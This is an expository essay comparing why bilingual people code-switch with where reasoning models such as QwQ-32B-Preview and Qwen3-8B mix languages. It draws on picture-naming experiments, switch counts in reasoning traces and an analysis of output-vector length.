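# Why bilinguals switch language and where reasoning models do: a comparison of triggers

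## Code-switching in people and language mixing in reasoning models

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages by one person within a single conversation or sentence. Bilingual people do it at home, at work and online, and linguists have studied it for decades. Language models now do something that looks similar. For example, a model given a mathematics problem in Chinese may work through it mostly in Chinese but switch to English for a word or half a sentence. Researchers usually call this language mixing.

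Psycholinguists have linked human switches to words that are slow to come to mind, topics the speaker learned about in the other language, and names that belong to both languages. Researchers have recently begun to record where models switch, and some of the places look similar. The human explanations may still not apply to models, so it helps to keep "code-switching" for people and "language mixing" for models. The human term carries assumptions about purpose that would need evidence in a model's case.

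### Switching in speech

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a study of language mixing in reasoning models, uses the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton's broad definition of code-switching as multilingual people mixing languages while communicating. Social identity and proficiency both influence when they do so.

Linguists classify switches by where they occur. An intersentential switch occurs between sentences, as in "Ya llegué. Where are you?" (the Spanish means "I've arrived"). An intrasentential switch occurs inside a sentence, as in "I was going to call you, pero se me olvidó" (the Spanish means "but I forgot"). The first word in the new language, "Where" or "pero" in these examples, is the switch point. Intrasentential switches are more useful for identifying triggers, because the speaker could have switched a few words earlier or later and did not.

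In a mixed sentence, one language, called the matrix language, normally supplies the grammar. In "Tengo que terminar el homework" ("I have to finish the homework"), the matrix language is Spanish because the verbs, article and word order are Spanish and only the noun is English. Studies of models tend to replace this grammatical test with a count. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, use the term for the main language of a model's whole response, and Lin and Jurgens follow them in taking whichever language has the most tokens. A program can count tokens easily, but the count doesn't show which language supplies the grammar of any particular sentence.

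Loanwords also make switches hard to identify. Spanish speakers who know no English say "fútbol", spell it the Spanish way and give it a Spanish plural. The word came from English but is now Spanish, so using it is not a switch. "Homework" in the sentence above is a switch because it belongs to the speaker's English. Many other words are still being adopted, and we often can't be sure whether a single foreign word in a sentence is a loanword or a switch. The same problem arises with models, because much of their mixing consists of single words.

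### How a second language can enter a model's text

A language model produces text in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example with five candidates to follow "the quick brown". "Fox" has a probability of 0.365, and the Chinese word for "fox" has 0.141. If the software draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, about one continuation in seven will be Chinese. The procedure doesn't fix a language beforehand, so anything that keeps a text in one language has to act through the probabilities.

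A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers, whereas an ordinary chat model answers straight away. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example of a trace that mixes languages. The question, in English, is how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The trace starts in English, where the model works out that the least common multiple is 60. It switches to Chinese to list the multiples of 60 up to 100, then returns to English and concludes that there is only one. The final answer is entirely in English. In the reasoning models Wang and colleagues tested, the mixing typically occurred in the trace, while the answer mostly stayed in the language of the prompt. They call the behaviour "code-switching-like",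 and the evidence does not yet support a much stronger description.

Training helps explain why traces are so free in form. Many reasoning models have gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, has it generate many attempts at each, and adjusts it to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. The program checks only the final answer, so a correct answer receives the same reward whether the trace uses one language or two.

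### Counting switches in QwQ-32B-Preview

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of where a reasoning model switches languages. It covers Chinese and English, mainly in QwQ-32B-Preview, an RLVR-trained reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Language switches are awkward to count in mathematical writing, because a Chinese student who writes "sin x" or "triangle ABC" in Latin letters has not switched to English. Li and colleagues therefore use a program that removes formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters, which belong to no particular language. Their definition also treats computer code as neutral. The program then sorts the remaining text by script. It labels runs of Chinese characters as Chinese and runs of plain Latin letters as English, except for single letters, function names such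 as "ln", variable names such as "ab", and strings of two or three capitals, which usually name points in geometry. It records a switch wherever two neighbouring runs differ in language.

The experiment used MATH500, a set of 500 problems at high-school and early undergraduate level, with every problem in both Chinese and English. Language mixing appeared in 77.4% of the answers to Chinese prompts, which averaged 7.22 switches per problem. It appeared in 0.6% of the answers to English prompts, or three out of 500.

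The Chinese figure is high, but English made up only 4.28% of the tokens in those responses, and switches were 217 tokens apart on average. The program also counts the switch into English and the switch back separately, so a single English word in a Chinese sentence counts as two switches. An average of 7.22 switches therefore means between three and four stretches of English per problem.

Li and colleagues had the software take the most probable token at every step, with no random draw. This matters for any theory of triggers because it rules out chance switches like the one in the toy example about the fox, where a Chinese word could be drawn from fourth place on the list. At every switch point in these traces, the token in the other language was the most probable one.

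However, the detection rule could count a solution otherwise wholly in Chinese as mixed because of one English heading. In some of the traces that Li and colleagues print, a Chinese solution ends with the heading "Final Answer", and nothing in the rule as they describe it would filter that heading out. They do not break the switches down by kind, so how much of the 77.4% comes from headings is unknown. The average of 7.22 is less affected, since a closing heading adds one switch, or two if more Chinese follows. The rule also has no test for loanwords, so it counts a Western surname in a Chinese sentence as English, even where Chinese mathematicians would write it in Latin letters themselves.

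Still, the printed traces clearly show real mixing. In one, the task in Chinese is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The trace gives the conversion formulas in Chinese but uses the English word "undefined" for the division. It then restates the given point in an English clause, returns to Chinese for the radius, and from then on repeatedly uses the English phrase "positive y-axis" inside Chinese sentences. A filter problem could not produce this pattern. The example in the other direction contains less mixing. A trace in English about an invented currency gives the result in a short Chinese phrase meaning "the consistent result is", followed by "6 Trinkets", and then concludes in English.

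### Four patterns

Li and colleagues read the outputs of QwQ-32B-Preview and distinguished four kinds of switch. The examples below are translated, and italics mark words that were in English in the original.

| Pattern | Example | Reason that Li and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | When x = 0, the division will be *undefined*. | Greater precision, or fewer tokens |
| Technical term | I recall a method called *polynomial long division*. | Limited capacity to store specialised translations |
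| Set format | So the answer comes to 13535. *Final Answer* | Formats in the fine-tuning data, or stock phrases that training has not aligned across languages |
| Full switch | Perhaps I should simplify further. Or, *maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product* (and the trace goes on in English) | A fresh start, or a search for cues in another language |

Short phrases are the most common kind, by their account, and their example is "undefined". One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", as in a meaningless effort, and the other can suggest that something is not yet defined. Each takes two tokens, while the English word takes one. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from an example, and "undefined" is also a technical term of mathematics, so it could fit equally well in the second row of the table, which gives a different reason. The patterns are therefore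 useful as a first sorting but should not be mistaken for four separate causes.

The set formats include phrases within sentences as well as headings. For example, a trace may begin a sentence with "wait a minute" in English and continue in Chinese about the need to double-check a conclusion. Full switches occur mainly on harder problems, when the model has run into an error or cannot find a way forward. Li and colleagues note that the model often fails to reach the right answer even after switching.

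### Models that stay in English

Other reasoning models do not mix languages in this way. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that mix languages. The researchers used a language model to rewrite difficult factual questions as mixtures of English with twelve other languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Toba Batak. They gave these questions to open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and GPT-OSS families (they report nine models but list ten), and examined reasoning only in the variants built for it. The reasoning traces were consistently in English, even when most of the question was in another language. Winata and colleagues attribute this to reasoning training data that is largely in English.

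This mostly does not contradict Li and colleagues, because QwQ-32B-Preview also stays in English once it starts there, in all but three cases out of 500. The models differ in how often they start in another language. The definitions also differ. Wang and colleagues count any tokens in the trace that are not in the language of the prompt as language mixing, so an English trace for a mostly Bengali question is entirely mixed. Li and colleagues look for changes of language within the response, so by their definition the same trace contains no switch. Their definition is the relevant one for studying triggers, because a trace that never changes language has no switch points to explain.

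Spontaneous mixing extends beyond one Chinese model when prompts are not in English. Lin and Jurgens collected 7,000 traces from 15 models, using prompts in 18 languages, with each prompt in a single language. They found many mixed traces and contrasted this with the result of Winata and colleagues. They left English prompts out of their measurements because these rarely lead to mixing. Prompts in most of the other languages led to traces mostly in English. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts tended to produce traces mostly in Chinese. That pattern would be surprising in people, who might be expected to mix languages that are related or spoken side by side.

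The s1 models studied by Yong and colleagues are an intermediate case. They learned to reason by imitating a thousand English traces, without any RLVR of their own. When they were given mathematics problems in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in their traces were purely English. Most of the mixing followed a pattern that the researchers call "quote-and-think". In a Japanese problem about the fibre needed for a robe, for example, the model copies a phrase from the question in quotation marks, glosses it as "white fibers the half amount", and works out in English what "the half" refers to. Of the sentences that mixed languages without quotation marks, at least 70% still used words from the question. Lin and Jurgens point out that people also quote in the original language. Switching language to quote needs little explanation, because the foreign words are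 already in the source.

The rates from these studies are not directly comparable because the studies measure language in different units. Wang and colleagues identified the language of each line of a trace and report that reasoning stays mostly in Chinese when the prompt is Chinese. Li and colleagues scanned for single words and found English in three-quarters of answers to Chinese prompts. The studies tested different versions of QwQ, which may explain part of the gap, but the difference in units alone could produce much of it. A Chinese line containing the word "undefined" would still be classified as Chinese line by line, while a word scan would find English in it.

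### Where the comparison came from

Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere were among the first to study language mixing in models closely. Their concern was chat users rather than a comparison of models with bilinguals. A user who writes in Korean wants a reply in Korean, but some of the chat models they tested answered in English or inserted stray foreign words. They called this "language confusion" and reserved "code-switching" for people's natural alternation between languages. In 15 replies by Cohere's Command R to Chinese prompts, they found nine places where the text switched to English. Researchers on bilingualism call such places "switch points", but Marchisio and colleagues thought that term implies intention, so they coined "confusion point" to mark the model's version as an error.

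Marchisio and colleagues make the same distinction in their measurements. Their word-level detector ignores capitalised words, which are often acronyms or names, because a Japanese writer may well put "AI" in Latin letters in a Japanese sentence. Li and colleagues filter out only short strings of capitals, so they would count a capitalised surname as language mixing.

People began comparing language mixing in models with human code-switching when reasoning models appeared. In early January 2025, users of OpenAI's o1 noticed Chinese in its displayed reasoning. Gizmodo quoted one of them, Rishab Jain, who did not understand why it had appeared when no part of the conversation was in Chinese. TechSpot collected several theories. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspected that AI companies were buying expert reasoning data from suppliers based in China. Matthew Guzdial of the University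 of Alberta thought that a model does not distinguish between languages and processes everything as text. Tiezhen Wang, a bilingual engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, compared the behaviour with a personal habit. Wang prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese, because each digit is a single syllable, but uses English for subjects like unconscious bias, having first learned about them in English.

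The comparison is good partly because it offers two different explanations, one based on economy of expression and the other on where a person learned something. Neither could be tested on o1 at the time. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said that such observations are impossible to back up because the system is so opaque.

Both explanations reappear later that year in the work of Li and colleagues, who could inspect full traces. They say human bilinguals switch to be precise, to fill lexical gaps (meanings for which one language has no ready word) and to save mental effort. They then suggest that models may share these needs, with token count taking the place of effort. They write that the first two of their four patterns in particular "mirror common human multilingual behavior", and by the end of the paper they call language mixing a "deliberate strategy". The patterns alone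 don't support that stronger claim, which Li and colleagues base on accuracy experiments. Those experiments test whether switching helps and provide little evidence about what triggers it.

Papers still disagree about whether language mixing in reasoning models is an error. Lin and Jurgens liken one common kind of switch, in which a trace translates part of the prompt into a language with more training data, to compensatory switching, where people fall back on their stronger language. A month later, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) used the human term for an error, applying "unexpected code-switching" to text in a language that a model's response should not contain. Part of the disagreement is about standards rather than facts. A chat reply in the wrong language fails a user who expected another one, but it is much less clear what standard a private reasoning trace should meet, so switching there is hard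 to call an error without further argument.

### What a shared trigger would mean

Here, a trigger is a condition under which switches are more frequent than they are otherwise. The definition doesn't refer to minds or training, so it applies to both speech transcripts and reasoning traces. Careful counting might find the same trigger in both. For example, bilingual engineers and QwQ-32B-Preview might both tend to switch into English at technical terms. Such a match could mean three things.

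The similarity between bilinguals and reasoning models could be no more than a shared description. Both would then "switch at technical terms" only in the sense that cyclists and lorries both "slow down on hills". The counts of switches would be correct, but they would not let anyone use a new fact about one to predict the behaviour of the other.

The engineer and the model may switch languages for the same reason. Perhaps the engineer learned the vocabulary from English textbooks, and the model's training data contained it mainly in English, because more of the material that uses it is in English. If so, both should keep a term in Chinese when they encountered it mostly in Chinese, and changing their exposure should change where they switch. Researchers can test both predictions.

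The similarity could also be a shared mechanism, meaning that the steps between cause and switch correspond as well. Two systems can share a cause without sharing a mechanism, as when a person and a thermostat both respond to a cold room. In many accounts of bilingual speech, words from both languages become active together and the speaker has to suppress one language. To claim the same of a model, researchers would need to find internal processes that correspond to this joint activation and suppression, and show that interfering with them changes where the model switches.

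## How easily a word can be retrieved

The most ordinary reason to switch languages is that a word came to mind sooner in the other one. Someone telling a story in Spanish might say "stapler" because they think of it before "grapadora". A word's lexical accessibility is how quickly and reliably a speaker can retrieve it. Psycholinguists can time retrieval in milliseconds, so they can test this trigger more directly than most. A model has no retrieval time to measure, but researchers at Alibaba have worked out part of why a model picks a word in the wrong language, using its translations rather than its reasoning traces.

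### From a concept to a spoken word

Suppose a Dutch-English bilingual has to name a picture of a mountain in English. Seeing the picture activates the concept of a mountain. Activation spreads from the concept to the words that express it, "mountain" and the Dutch "berg", and to some with related meanings, such as "hill". Words the speaker uses often, or has used recently, need less activation to become available. The speaker then selects one word, retrieves its sounds and says it.

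*The Relationship between Language Control, Semantic Control and Nonverbal Control* describes an experiment in which Dutch-English bilinguals named pictures in English while ignoring a distractor word. Some distractors sounded like the picture's Dutch name, as "berm" sounds like "berg". These distractors affected naming more than unrelated words did, so the Dutch name must have been active even though the task called only for English. According to the Inhibitory Control Model, which *Adaptive language control between comprehension and production in bilinguals* summarises, the speaker suppresses the unwanted language in proportion to its activation.

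Bialystok, Craik and colleagues (2009) report in *Bilingual Minds* that bilingual adults typically take longer than monolinguals to retrieve single words. Frequency of use may also explain this delay, according to one of three accounts that Sadat and colleagues (2015) review. On this account, a person who divides the day between two languages says "spoon" less often than a person who speaks only English, so the bilingual retrieves it a little more slowly, as they would a rarer word.

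The two languages also compete when bilinguals produce whole sentences. In *The effect of lexical accessibility on Spanish-English intra-sentential codeswitching*, bilinguals producing sentences in Spanish switched to English more often when the English word was easier for them to retrieve. They also took longer to speak on those trials, even when they used only Spanish. An easily retrieved English word therefore seems to slow speakers down whether or not they say it.

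### Missing words and slow words

People often explain a switch by saying that the language they were speaking has no word for what they mean, and sometimes this is true. *On the communicative utility of code-switching* (Li, Scontras and Futrell, 2024) repeats an example from earlier research, the Spanish "cariño", which combines liking and affection in a way that no single English word does. In other cases the word exists but the speaker doesn't know it. Spanish has a term for a gearbox, but someone who learned about cars in English may never have come across it.

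A slow word is one that the speaker knows, would recognise at once and might well produce tomorrow. Extra time helps a speaker find a slow word but not a missing one. A missing word forces a switch or a paraphrase every time, whereas a slow word should lead to a switch only sometimes.

Proficiency affects whether a word is more likely to be missing or just slow to retrieve. *The role of unintentional/involuntary codeswitching* compares fluent bilinguals with low-fluency speakers of Spanish, who lapse into their first language, apparently without meaning to, and cannot always keep up a conversation in Spanish alone. Missing words are a plausible cause of those lapses. With fluent speakers, a transcript rarely shows which cause applies, because "stapler" looks the same whether the speaker didn't know "grapadora" or was slow to retrieve it. An experiment can rule out missing words by using only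 words that the speaker knows in both languages.

### Naming pictures in either language

Gollan and Ferreira (2009) had Spanish-English bilinguals name pictures, sometimes in one language only and sometimes in whichever language they liked. According to de Bruin, Samuel and Duñabeitia (2018), in *Voluntary language switching*, balanced bilinguals switched language on 35% of the trials where they could choose, compared with 24% for unbalanced bilinguals, who are clearly stronger in one language. An explanation based on retrieval speed predicts a difference in this direction, because speakers with one much stronger language less often think of the word in their weaker language first.

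The unbalanced group also named pictures faster in their weaker language when they were free to choose a language than when they had to stay in the weaker one. Gollan and Ferreira suggested that, given the choice, these speakers used the weaker language only when its word came easily. In the single-language block they also had to name pictures whose words were hard to retrieve, which slowed their average. However, the speed-up also appeared for pictures with no strong tie to either language, so choosing easy words cannot fully explain it.

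This argument is partly circular, because part of the evidence that a word was easy is that the speaker chose it. De Bruin and colleagues dealt with this by measuring ease beforehand. They tested Spanish-Basque bilinguals in the Basque Country, all of whom had learned both languages by the age of seven. Participants first saw 30 pictures with their names in both languages. They then named each picture once in Basque and once in Spanish, which gave a naming speed for each word and each person. After that, they completed 360 trials in which they could choose either language, with each picture appearing twelve times. Participants had just seen all the names, and in the single-language blocks they got at least 95% of them right on average, so not knowing a word can have had almost no effect on their choices.

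Across the 96 people in the combined analysis, the slower someone had been to name a picture in Basque, the more often they later named it in Spanish, and vice versa. This is good evidence that retrieval speed influences language choice, but the influence is modest. The statistical model implies that a typical picture had about a 43% chance of being named in Spanish, compared with about 48% for a picture named one standard deviation more slowly in Basque. A single naming is a noisy measure of how accessible a word is, so the true effect is probably larger, but it would have to be much larger to account for most of the choices.

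The relationship also depended on using each speaker's own speeds. It disappeared when de Bruin and colleagues replaced them with the average speed for each picture across all participants. General word frequency did not predict choice either, but that result is weaker evidence because they had matched the Spanish and Basque names for frequency and used only 30 pictures. Still, choice seems to depend on how readily the individual speaker can retrieve the word, and general word frequency seems to be a poor guide to that.

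Free choice also made people faster. In the first experiment, participants took 876 milliseconds on average to name a picture when they had to stay in one language. In the free block, they took 807 milliseconds when they kept the language of the previous picture and 853 when they changed it, so even switching was faster than naming in a compulsory language. Mixing two languages doesn't produce this benefit by itself. In a second experiment, when flags showed participants which language to use, they were slower in the mixed block than in the single-language blocks, at 883 milliseconds against 841. *Dual-tasking while using two languages* reports a similar advantage for free choice in Mandarin-English bilinguals who were also responding to tones. They took 1,046 milliseconds when they chose the language and 1,250 when it was cued.

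The switch rates need more caution. De Bruin and colleagues' participants changed language on about 41% of free trials, but some of them did so because the instructions told them to use the first word that came to mind and not to use one language throughout. Balanced bilinguals did not switch more than the others in this study, contrary to Gollan and Ferreira's result, but all the participants were highly proficient in both languages, which left less room for a difference.

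In *Speaking Two Languages for the Price of One*, Kleinman and Gollan (2016) had 171 Spanish-English bilingual students, across two studies, name recurring drawings under different rules for choosing a language. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, describes four blocks. In one, students named each picture in whichever language was easier and used that language whenever the picture returned. In another, a cue indicated which language to use. The other two were English only and Spanish only. Switching languages between pictures usually slows naming, and it did so in the cued block. It did not slow naming in the block where students chose the language, as long as they kept to one language per picture.

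Kleinman and Gollan conclude that switching causes no delay when the word is more accessible in the other language. But always naming a picture in the same language might also remove the delay, whichever language was easier at first, because all the practice is then in that language. A block in which each picture kept a randomly assigned language would separate the two explanations, but none of these four does that.

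When students could choose freely without the consistency rule, most did not stick to one language per picture, and switching slowed them down again. This is hard to explain if retrieval speed is the only trigger, because a person should then mostly give the same picture the same name, except where both words come to mind about equally quickly.

Gross and Kaushanskaya (2015), as summarised by de Bruin and colleagues, let bilingual children choose which language to name pictures in. The children used their weaker language more for words that were frequent or learned early in that language, and for pictures that had fewer alternative names in it. Having two possible words for something in a language can apparently make a speaker less likely to use either.

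### Words with no close equivalent

A word and its translation may not be interchangeable in conversation, although picture naming treats them as if they were. Li, Scontras and Futrell tested whether speakers switch when the language they are leaving expresses the meaning less well. Their example is "basement". The official Chinese equivalent is "dìxiàshì", but the two words may call up different pictures because Chinese cities have far more tall apartment blocks than family houses. "Cat" and "māo" don't differ in this way, so bilinguals should have less reason to switch when talking about a cat.

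To test this, Li, Scontras and Futrell needed to measure how close the nearest Chinese word is to an English one. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text, in this case Wikipedia. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Other researchers had already aligned the Chinese and English vectors in a shared space. Li, Scontras and Futrell took the 150,000 most frequent words in each language and, for any English word, looked up the nearest Chinese one.

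The switches came from Chinese speakers, in posts on forums for Chinese students in Pittsburgh and in recorded conversations in Hong Kong. For each switched noun, the researchers found a similarly structured sentence entirely in Chinese and took the noun in the same position. For example, they paired a post saying that the living room also has a small "balcony" (in English) with one saying that a kitchen has a small bar (all in Chinese). They then used Google Translate to translate the Chinese noun into English, and compared how far "balcony" and "bar" each lie from their nearest Chinese neighbours.

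In both settings, the switched nouns were farther from the nearest Chinese word than the other nouns were. In the forum posts, the average cosine similarity to that word was 0.434 for switched nouns and about 0.468 for the others, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. In conversation, the figures were 0.448 and about 0.461. Li, Scontras and Futrell also report distances, which show the same pattern but add little independent evidence. The averages are consistent with vectors of length one, for which cosine similarity determines distance.

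The differences are small. Based on the test statistics, the switched nouns lie about a third of a standard deviation farther from Chinese in the forum posts and about an eighth in conversation. Small effects can be real, but a flaw in the comparison can produce them more easily than large ones, and there is a plausible flaw. Every comparison word was translated into English from Chinese, so each was bound to have a Chinese counterpart, which the switched words might lack. Even if bilinguals switched at random, the English words they chose might therefore lie farther from Chinese than English words that a program translated from Chinese. One remedy would be to translate the switched nouns into Chinese and back before measuring them.

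Another worry is word frequency, for which Li, Scontras and Futrell describe no control. Rarer words tend to have less reliable vectors, which could place them farther from their translations. The paper's comparison words for "basement" include "car", "school" and "entrance", all very common. So the distance could partly reflect how rare a word is, and rare words are also slower to retrieve. The example itself is similarly ambiguous. A student looking for a flat in Pittsburgh reads "basement" in English listings every day, which would make the word quick to retrieve even if "dìxiàshì" meant exactly the same.

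Li, Scontras and Futrell use retrieval to explain why the difference is smaller in conversation. A speaker under time pressure may switch even though a close Chinese word exists, because there is no time to find it, whereas someone typing can search for longer and has to change keyboards to switch. This explanation is plausible, though the two collections also differ in place and subject. If it is right, the same data include switches made because Chinese has no good word and switches made because the speaker hasn't found the word yet, and the second kind is more common when people are in a hurry.

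### The runners-up in Qwen3-8B

A model scores all its tokens at every step, so the Thai word for "mountain" takes as long to retrieve as the English one. The closest equivalent to accessibility is a token's rank by score.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, examined ranks in Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run with or without a reasoning trace. They studied translation rather than reasoning. The model translated English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. Zhang and colleagues kept only sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, so any Latin letters in the output count as an error. They define a confusion point as any step at which the candidates that the software may draw include a token in a different language from the previous token, whether or not the model actually switches.

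At these points the wrong-language token ranked first 56.74% of the time, and a right-language token was among the top three 99.29% of the time. The model would therefore have switched language more often than not even without random sampling. Zhang and colleagues tested this by always taking the most probable token, which reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

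The 99.29% shows that the model nearly always had a token in the right language near the top of its ranking. This is weaker than their interpretation, that the model knows the correct answer, because the token could be the start of the right word, or of a vague or mistaken one. Similarly, a Spanish speaker who has never learned the word for a gearbox can still say "cosa" ("thing").

A better test is to force the model to stay in the right language and check whether the translation gets worse. Zhang and colleagues did this with a small network, called a gate, that predicts at each step which scripts are acceptable, so that the software can block tokens in the others. With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the share containing stray Chinese or Japanese fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. The average score for translation quality stayed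 at 12.1 (unrelated to the 12.1% above). This is encouraging, but most translations had no stray words, so the average would barely change even if the replacements were poor. Human ratings of only the replaced words would be more informative.

In their example of the error, the model seems to have used the wrong word even though the right one exists. A Korean sentence about police officers entering a yard contains the English word "yard" instead of the everyday Korean word "madang". Korean has no lexical gap here, and a model that translates into Korean presumably has access to the word. However, the task was translation from English, so the model may have copied "yard" from the prompt. Copying cannot explain Chinese characters in a Hebrew translation of an English sentence, for which Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation.

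### Why a worse-fitting word can win

Just before choosing a token, the model has compressed the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output vector *e*. The token's score, or logit, is

logit = |*h*| × |*e*| × cos(*h*, *e*)

where |*h*| and |*e*| are the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine measures how closely they point the same way. We can think of the cosine as how well the token fits the context. The length of *h* is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it cannot favour one over another. The length of *e* can. A token with a long output vector gets a higher score than a token with a short one that fits equally well.

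In a made-up example, |*h*| is 50. A Thai word has an output vector of length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.30, so its logit is 50 × 1.0 × 0.30 = 15.0. An English word fits slightly worse, with a cosine of 0.28, but its vector has length 1.15, so its logit is 50 × 1.15 × 0.28 = 16.1. To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises Euler's number (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and scales the results to add up to one. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends on the difference between their logits. Here the difference of 1.1 makes the English word about three times as likely as the Thai word, although the Thai word fits better. Dividing each logit by the vector's length, |*e*|, removes the effect of length. The scores become 15.0 and 14.0, which makes the Thai word 2.7 times as likely as the English word.

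An English vector only about 7% longer than the Thai one would tie with it. But length multiplies the fit, so it adds very little to the score of a word that hardly fits. With a cosine of 0.02, the long English vector would score 1.15, far too low to be chosen. This matches reasonably well with the errors people notice, in which the intruding word usually has the right meaning but is in the wrong language.

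The explanation depends on tokens of well-resourced languages having longer vectors, and Zhang and colleagues checked this. They took the longest 5% of output vectors in each model and counted how many belonged to each script. If script made no difference, this group would include 5% of the tokens in every script. In Qwen3-8B, it included 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.61% of Latin tokens and 0.14% of tokens in all other scripts (about 27 of more than 19,000). A likely reason is that training adjusts a token's vector whenever that token is the correct next one, which happens much less often for Thai or Hebrew tokens, but Zhang and colleagues did not trace how the imbalance develops.

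If vector length causes these errors, models with more long Chinese and Japanese vectors should insert more Chinese and Japanese characters. Zhang and colleagues report the numbers needed for this comparison but do not make it. All four models in the table were translating without a reasoning trace.

| Model | Chinese and Japanese tokens in the longest 5% | Translations with stray Chinese or Japanese | Latin tokens in the longest 5% | Translations with stray Latin letters |
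|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.74% | 4.5% | 4.61% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.52% | 1.0% | 5.50% | 4.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.38% | 3.0% | 5.95% | 8.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.94% | 0.2% | 5.04% | 1.0% |

The prediction holds fairly well for Chinese and Japanese. Qwen3-8B is highest on both measures and Gemma3-12B lowest, though the two models in the middle are in the reverse of the predicted order. The prediction fails for Latin script, where the share of long vectors hardly varies but the error rate varies twelvefold. Perhaps the Latin errors are mostly copies of the English source. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only four models, which also differ in many other ways.

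The gate's training provides more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the scripts of the model's own best candidates, once using the ordinary ranking and once using a ranking with the effect of vector length removed. For Qwen3-8B, the first version cut translations with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 6.2%, and the second cut them to 2.0%, so correcting for length helps to identify the right language. But for stray Chinese and Japanese, the first version had already achieved nearly all of the reduction, from 4.5% to 0.5%, so vector length is one cause among several.

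Vector length is the best-understood mechanism for language mixing, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, because both have long vectors, or between two poorly resourced languages, because both have short ones. The best-documented case of mixing in reasoning is English in Chinese text, which Li and colleagues counted in the reasoning traces of QwQ-32B-Preview. If that model's vectors are like those of Qwen3-8B, length should even push it slightly towards Chinese, yet it moved from Chinese to English on most problems and in the other direction on almost none. Averages for a whole script could hide differences between particular words, so researchers could check the vectors of the words at which QwQ-32B-Preview switches.

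Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate on reasoning models, using programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B produced stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 1.50% of responses, and the gate reduced this to 0.06%. The reduction doesn't establish that vector length causes the errors in reasoning mode, because Zhang and colleagues report no ranks or scores for these responses.

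### Is vector length a kind of word frequency?

The effect of output vector length in models partly resembles the frequency effect in humans. Bilinguals find it easier to retrieve words they use often, whatever the topic. A token with a long vector has an advantage in every context where it fits at all, and long vectors seem to go with languages that were common in training. In both cases, past exposure can favor a word over one that suits the context slightly better. Zhang and colleagues do not draw this parallel. It is an inference from comparing their results with the picture-naming studies.

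In de Bruin and colleagues' experiment, a person's own naming speed predicted their choice of language, but the group average did not. The equivalent claim about models would be that each model's own vector lengths predict its switches better than another model's lengths do. This can be tested, but the table above is only a crude first look because it compares whole scripts rather than words.

The human effect also changes over minutes. Someone who has just heard "grapadora" will retrieve it more quickly, but a model's output vectors stay fixed once training ends. Recent words can still affect a model through its hidden state. So frequency and recent use, which both make a word more available in accounts of human speech, act through different parts of the formula in a model.

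The frequency effect in people also occurs within a language, where common English words are retrieved faster than rare ones. If vector length has the same effect in models, a model should favour words with long vectors over equally fitting words with short vectors in the same language. An experimenter could also shorten the vectors of a random half of the English words that tend to intrude. Intrusions should then fall for those words but not for the rest. If they did, "accessibility" could fairly describe a cause in models, as it does in people. Until someone runs the experiment, the word describes only the outcome in models.

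### The case of "undefined"

Li and colleagues attribute QwQ-32B-Preview's use of "undefined" in a Chinese trace to greater precision or fewer tokens. The switch could also reflect a lexical gap or a simple preference.

A gap is the least likely of the three. Li and colleagues list two Chinese equivalents, "wú yìyì" (literally "without meaning") and "wèi dìngyì" ("not defined"). Chinese schoolbooks ordinarily use the first for a fraction with a zero denominator, so it surely appears in the data of a model trained on large amounts of Chinese mathematics. Li and colleagues do propose something like a gap for technical terms, but "undefined" is a poor candidate.

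The argument from precision is not much better. "Wú yìyì" can also describe a pointless effort, but no reader would take it that way in a sentence about dividing by zero. Li and colleagues object that "wèi dìngyì" can suggest something not yet defined, but so can the English word, as in the error "undefined variable", which a programmer fixes by defining the variable.

When the software picks a word's first token, it does not count how many more the word will need, which weakens the more promising idea that models switch language to save tokens. Training could have built in a habit of choosing short words, but a reward for correct answers gives no direct credit for saving one token in a trace of thousands.

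The number of tokens could matter for a reason other than saving them. At this point in the trace, "undefined" competes with the first token of each Chinese equivalent. Suppose "undefined" has a probability of 0.40, the first token of "wú yìyì" 0.35 and the first token of "wèi dìngyì" 0.25. Chinese is more probable overall, at 0.60, but that probability is divided between two synonyms. Because Li and colleagues always selected the most probable token, the model would write the English word. Sampling according to these probabilities would produce Chinese six times out of ten.

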